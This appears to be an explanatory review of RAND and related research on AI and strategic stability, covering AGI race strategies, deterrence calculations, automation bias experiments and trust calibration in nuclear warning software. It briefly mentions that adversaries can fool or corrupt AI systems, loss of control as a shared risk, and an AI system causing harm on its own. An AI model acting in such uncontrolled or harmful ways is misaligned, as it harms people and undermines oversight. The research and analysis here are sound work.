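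They argue against racing to AGI because too many things would have to go right. According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous critique, they identify five assumptions: that the United States will get to AGI first, that the benefits will come quickly, that rivals will not attack in the meantime, that the advantage will last, and that society will cope with the disruption. If each assumption had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about one in three.

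The first main part of the strategy is to make the American AI industry harder to disrupt, so that a rival would gain little by attacking it. The second is to develop defenses quickly against new AI-enabled weapons, so that a rival's breakthrough would be less dangerous. For this purpose, according to the critique, Frelinger and Mueller would create a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI.

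A variant of Ellsberg's calculation shows how this could work. Let A be the cost to a country of attacking a rival's AI effort, q the chance that the attack would succeed, L the loss if the rival gained a decisive advantage from AGI, and p the perceived chance that it would do so. Attacking looks better than waiting when

p > A/(q × L).

Suppose A is 30, q is 0.8 and L is 100 for both China and the United States. Each would attack if it thought the chance of its rival gaining a decisive advantage was above about 38 percent. If the United States protects its AI industry well enough to halve q for China, China's threshold rises to 75 percent. If American defenses against AI-enabled weapons also reduce L to 60 for the United States, its threshold rises to about 63 percent. American spending alone then gives both countries less reason to attack.

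In the 2025 collection, Mueller described three ways to discourage an attack on an AI project: make the attack likely to fail, threaten retaliation, or make peace more attractive. Rideout relies mainly on the first. This makes sense if the attack is likely to be covert, because a government cannot retaliate until it knows whom to blame.

### Objections to Rideout

The anonymous critique is more favorable to the account of the problem than to the proposed strategy. Its main objection is that AGI might improve itself, which nuclear weapons cannot do. If each improvement led quickly to the next, a country that had carefully ridden out the transition might never catch up. This is a serious objection to the second part of the strategy, because defenses take time to build. It is weaker against the first part, because a country whose AI industry is hard to disrupt is also better placed to keep up.

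Another objection in the critique is that Frelinger and Mueller contradict themselves by doubting that a government could tell when a rival was close to AGI while wanting an intelligence center that could spot dangerous uses of AI early enough to respond. These tasks differ more than the critique suggests. A program may give no outward sign of how capable it is, but a country has to build and test a swarm of drones where satellites might see it. The objection is stronger for cyber weapons, which a country can build and test indoors.

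China might also misread the strategy, a problem that missile defense shares. A country that protects its AI industry could be preparing to defend itself, or to exploit its lead without fear of attack. If China in the example assumed the second and doubled its estimate of L to 200, its threshold would fall from 75 percent back to about 38 percent, and the protection would not have improved stability.

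The critique's final objection is that Rideout may cost more than its authors suggest. Spare capacity, dispersed facilities and new agencies cost money and could slow American companies. RAND published a partial answer in July 2026, arguing that if harmful AI incidents become more common, the ability to manage them could be a competitive advantage.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, offers a RAND alternative called Resilient Equilibrium. It extends Rideout's emphasis on resilience to the whole of society, including power, water and disaster recovery. It also includes continued investment in AI, better intelligence, and formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, but the promises address the objection about Beijing more directly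 than Rideout does. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, gives some theoretical support for cooperation with a game-theory model of the race in which shared risks, such as misuse and loss of control, can give rivals a reason to work together.

### Changes since 2018

RAND's researchers do not all hold the same views, and none of these works formally replaces the 2018 paper. Comparing them with that paper still shows which of its conclusions have lasted.

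| Conclusion in 2018 | Status by 2026 | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| A capability can be dangerous just because rivals believe in it | Kept | Mitre, Mueller and Mazarr apply it to AGI |
| An enemy can fool or corrupt AI systems | Kept | Burdette and colleagues build their case for hiding on it |
| AI might expose mobile missiles and submarines | Revised | Burdette and colleagues expect AI to help hiders more than the workshops did |
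| Advice to leaders is a main route for AI into nuclear decisions | No longer central | Most of the attention goes to cyberattack, conventional war and the race to AGI |
| Analysts can set superintelligence aside | Dropped | Mazarr and others plan for the period before it arrives |

Geist has taken part in several of these changes. Geist's publications listed by RAND include a study of what even superintelligent computers cannot do and a model for assessing the risk of escalation in a nuclear crisis. The drop in attention to AI advice is harder to defend, because language models have made AI advisers much more practical than they were in 2018.

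Although RAND's subject has changed, it still relies mainly on expert workshops. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) drew the research agenda in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* from five workshops, and Geist and Lohn had earlier relied on three. The main exception is hacking, which RAND can now study through experiments.

The sharpest disagreement within RAND is about sudden breakthroughs. Mitre takes a wonder weapon seriously enough to list it first. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will come in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and that a weapon able to disarm another country is not a great danger. Mazarr worries more about a growing series of separate incidents, such as an attempt to make a lethal pathogen or an AI system that causes harm on its own. Other RAND researchers, including Geist, try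 to reconcile such opposing views in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

Mythos Preview modestly supports Mazarr's view. It was one of the most alarming advances of 2026, yet Epoch AI estimates it was only about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, so competitors that stayed on trend would match it in about that time. But this is evidence from one model in one field, and a seven-month lead in hacking could matter a great deal if a war began during those months.

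## 2025 and 2026: the argument that AI's effect depends on timing and confidence

RAND's researchers disagree about how suddenly AI will improve. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, thinks psychology and organizational habits will matter more than the technology itself. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, he argues that writers who expect AI to weaken stability and those who think the danger is exaggerated may both be right about the same application at different times in its life. If so, no application should be permanently classified as stabilizing or destabilizing.

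### Three periods of adoption

Horowitz adapts the "hype cycle" of the research firm Gartner, in which excitement about a new technology peaks early, collapses and then settles. His version tracks the gap between how well a system works and how well its users think it works.

In the period of overconfidence, users overrate the system and stop looking for its mistakes, which is automation bias. Leaders who overrate AI surveillance might also take more chances in a crisis. Distrust follows, often after an accident, and people don't rely on the system when they should, even though it has improved by then. Horowitz's example is the American Civil War, when Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loading and repeating rifles were mature. This choice probably hurt their army. In the period of calibration, users' expectations match the system's performance because they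 have more experience with it, so both errors become less likely.

This is a conceptual model, and Horowitz lists exceptions. DVD players improved steadily and never went through the cycle. Early accidents can turn an organization against a technology altogether. A little distrust can be useful, because officers who slightly underrate a good missile-warning system are more likely to question its alarms.

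### One warning system in three periods

Suppose a country's satellites and radars raise 100 false alarms over several years. Without AI, officers check each one and mistake two for real attacks. The country then adds AI software that classifies each alarm within seconds. On its own, the software would misclassify five of the 100 as attacks, including one of the two that the officers get wrong.

| Period | How officers use the software | False alarms that reach leaders as attacks |
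|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | They accept every verdict | 5 |
| Distrust | They ignore it and check every alarm themselves | 2 |
| Calibration | They let it dismiss 95 alarms and check the five it calls attacks | 1 |

The software is identical in every row. It more than doubles the number of false reports when officers trust it blindly, makes no difference when they ignore it, and halves the number when their trust is well calibrated. Officers with well-calibrated trust also learn within seconds which alarms need a closer look, so leaders have more time to think.

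The benefit depends on the software and the officers making different mistakes. If the software's five errors included both alarms that fool the officers, both would still get through. Officers would also have to accept that software trusted to dismiss 95 alarms might one day dismiss a real attack.

### Second-strike confidence as a predictor

Horowitz's other main claim is that the more a state trusts its ability to retaliate, the fewer risks it will take with AI in its nuclear forces. For example, if a strike on a country's leaders has a 2 percent chance of preventing retaliation, a system like Perimetr can lower that chance by at most 2 percentage points. If the chance is 50 percent, automation could lower it much more, and a government may accept a higher risk of accidents in return.

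Horowitz applies this reasoning to every country in the table except China, whose row extends it.

| Country | Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Caution, because it trusts its forces to survive | Senior officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks |
| Russia | More risk, because it feels weaker in conventional war and may rely on nuclear weapons earlier | The Poseidon torpedo and talk of uncrewed nuclear bombers |
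| China | More caution as its arsenal grows | Joint statement on human control in 2024, but a possible move toward launch on warning |
| Pakistan | Some temptation to automate | A promise of human control, despite very short warning times |
| North Korea | Strong temptation to automate | Very little public evidence |

Russia fits the theory, but it has more warheads than the United States, and specialists expect its submarines to remain hard to find, so Horowitz has to add conventional weakness to explain its behavior. With two explanations available, the theory can fit most outcomes. It can also become circular if analysts use the Poseidon torpedo as evidence that Russia is insecure and then use that insecurity to explain Poseidon. A fair test would need separate evidence of how many weapons each government expects to survive.

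A confident state may also be careful with its own nuclear forces while using AI to track a rival's missiles or fight conventional wars faster. The rival would then lose confidence and, by Horowitz's reasoning, take more risks. *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), a Texas National Security Review interview with Horowitz, covers the danger of machine-speed conflict, particularly for states with unstable second-strike forces. Those states may also be the least willing to promise human control of launches, because they have the most to gain from an automatic trigger, so an agreement could attract mainly the countries that need it least.

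### Regime type and accident rates

Another reason Horowitz expects autocrats to accept more risk is that they often distrust their own soldiers, who might refuse an order to launch. Software would leave fewer people between the leader and the weapon. Autocrats may at first be wary of giving power to machines, but Horowitz thinks their distrust of people could outweigh this, and that a Leninist system like China's may be especially prone to centralizing control. Su and Yuan concluded nearly the opposite, that the Communist Party's insistence on commanding the military could limit the risks of AI. Both could be right if the Party kept the launch decision for a few leaders and automated much of what happens below them.

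Views on AI also depend on how people explain the absence of an accidental nuclear war during the Cold War. Normal accident theory holds that complex, tightly connected systems will sooner or later fail in ways nobody foresaw. Adding AI to such systems is inherently risky if luck prevented a war, but people may be able to manage AI too if planning and training prevented it. The historical record can't settle which explanation is right, because even if the risk of accidental nuclear war had been 1 percent a year, there would have been a 46 percent chance of avoiding one in the 77 years since the first Soviet nuclear test.

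Horowitz reasons that AI's effect also depends on the pace of research. Slow progress would keep unready systems out of nuclear forces, while fast progress might soon make them reliable. The worst case is a pace in between, when militaries are enthusiastic enough to field systems that still have serious flaws.

### Experiments on automation bias

The evidence that people trust machines too much is far better than the evidence on AI in nuclear forces. In one experiment that Horowitz cites, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students use a simple flight simulator. According to Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond, while the rest had only gauges and a map. Students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

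The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another six. Students with the aid followed 65 percent of the wrong instructions and missed 41 percent of the unannounced events, compared with 3 percent for students without it. Yet the aided students gave more correct responses overall, about 89 to the other group's 84. That trade-off might be acceptable in a factory, but in nuclear warning one rare failure could matter more than thousands of correct responses.

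The results also complicate the idea of separate periods, because students underrated the aid while relying on it too much. They estimated that it announced 81 percent of events, but it announced 94 percent.

Professionals make similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. They had heard beforehand about five other signs of fire they could check, and afterward they said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

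*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a more recent experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent among the least experienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced. A warning system with a good peacetime record could build trust in a similar way.

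In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), a study of 120 medical students, correct computer alerts reduced the number of prescribing errors the students missed by 38 to 47 percent, while incorrect computer support increased that number by about 25 to 33 percent.

### What knowledge and training change

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn examined whether people who know more about AI use its advice differently. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain. In each of 10 rounds, participants had seven or 10 seconds to decide whether an airplane was friendly or hostile. Most then received advice, right or wrong, from a human analyst or an algorithm, and could change their answer.

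When the advice came from an algorithm, people with the least background in AI had an estimated 20 percent chance of changing their answer. The chance was 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. This fits the idea that a little knowledge is more dangerous than none or a lot, but the measure counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the drop to 16 percent could reflect either better judgment or stubbornness. A separate result suggests better judgment, at least among people who had done poorly during practice. In that group, the rate of using the algorithm correctly rose with background in AI, from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent.

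Another result also supports a period of overconfidence: people followed an algorithm more often than a human when the survey described the adviser as still in training. But the survey compared different people at one time, so it cannot show that anyone moves from overconfidence to calibration. In 2023, Horowitz and Kahn expected people to settle into stable overconfidence once a technology matured, which is less reassuring than the calibration described in Horowitz's 2026 article.

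A summer 2026 survey, reported in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, gives reason to doubt Horowitz's hope that everyday familiarity with AI will help. Among daily users of AI, 82 percent said they understood the basics of how it works, compared with 59 percent of all adults. But daily users judged 49 percent of statements about AI correctly, almost the same as the overall average of 48 percent.

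Training that warns people about automation bias looks more useful. In another experiment by Skitka, students given this warning followed an average of 2.6 out of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but the warning did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed. For nuclear forces, this suggests that training might help officers reject a false alarm but not notice an attack that the software had missed. Adding a second crew member did not reduce either error, which is worrying because nuclear forces rely on people to check each other.

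Findings on accountability are mixed. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that holding pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, though pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more. *Check the box!*, a study of hiring software, cites another flight experiment in which responsibility for accuracy reduced automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, drew on cases including Army and Navy air defense incidents, and recommended changes to design and procedures as well as training.

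### Lin's six conditions

Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher, takes a different approach in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, published in 2025. Lin sets aside two extremes: letting a computer decide to launch, which nobody seriously proposes, and word-processing software that completes a typist's words, which nobody minds. For everything in between, Lin lists six conditions that make a use of AI less risky:

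- Mistakes have minor consequences.
- Companies already use something similar.
- People have time to review the output.
- They can compare it with a clear right answer.
- The rest of the system works without the AI.
- Safeguards can limit the damage from a failure.

Predictive maintenance meets most or all of these conditions. Software that decides whether an attack is under way operates with enormous stakes, little time for review and no real attacks to learn from. Lin accepts that the conditions can't be measured on a common scale and suggests that a use is safer the more of them it meets. But counting conditions can mislead, because a use that meets five of them might still be unacceptable if a mistake could start a war.

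One of Lin's examples shows a limit of calibration. In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, which reported a Soviet attack. Lin argues that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have treated the attack as real, because a realistic tape imitates what every sensor would detect. Even officers who knew exactly how reliable the AI usually was could be fooled, unless they had a source of information independent of it. Lin's argument assumes that the AI would have had no data directly from the sensors. Such data exposed the false alarms of June 1980.

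Like Horowitz, Lin thinks the danger depends on a country's forces. Getting rid of vulnerable silo-based missiles, for example, would reduce the danger from AI errors without any change to the AI. Lin also suggests that software could continuously screen the people who have access to nuclear weapons and flag concerns for a human to review, a use that most frameworks overlook.

Analysts have continued to judge AI separately for each application since Horowitz's article appeared. In August 2026, Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation opposed reducing human involvement in launch decisions but urged the US military to use language models to study how conflicts escalate.

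### Whether nuclear forces can reach calibration

Horowitz concedes that the evidence is limited. The calibration period is the hardest part of the argument to accept for nuclear warning, because people learn how much to trust a machine by finding out when it was wrong. Users of maintenance software get that feedback constantly, since each part either fails or keeps working. Users of warning software get some from false alarms but none from real nuclear attacks.

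Replacing the model frequently makes the problem worse. Suppose a model assesses one serious false alarm a month and correctly identifies each as false. After 10 years, officers could be 95 percent confident that it misjudges fewer than 2.5 percent of such alarms. If the military replaced the model every six months, each version would assess only six alarms. Even if it judged all six correctly, officers could be 95 percent confident only that its error rate was below about 39 percent. They might still trust each new version because of the previous version's record.

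Developers now replace frontier models every few months, but a military could keep one version for years. It could also test each new version on recordings of past alarms before using it. Both steps would help with false alarms. However, the recordings would contain no attacks, so they couldn't test whether a model would detect one, and an old model would keep its flaws while rivals had more time to find them.

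Horowitz's article covers only AI built for specific tasks, not artificial general intelligence. Today's general-purpose models already make that distinction less clear. An officer who has watched a model summarize intelligence accurately for a year might trust its first judgment about a missile attack, even though it has no record on that task. Even experienced users could therefore become overconfident again with each new task.

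Timing therefore matters most for applications with plenty of feedback, such as maintenance and logistics, which were never the most dangerous. The lasting suspicion of AI in the older frameworks still seems justified when AI is used to judge whether an attack is under way, at least where officers have no independent way to check its output.

Countries may also go through the periods at different times. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to the collection that includes Horowitz's article, points out that new military technologies are spreading to more states, which weakens the old assumption that deterrence involves two sides. The United States could learn to use its warning software well while a rival still trusted its own too much, and American training would not prevent the rival's mistake.
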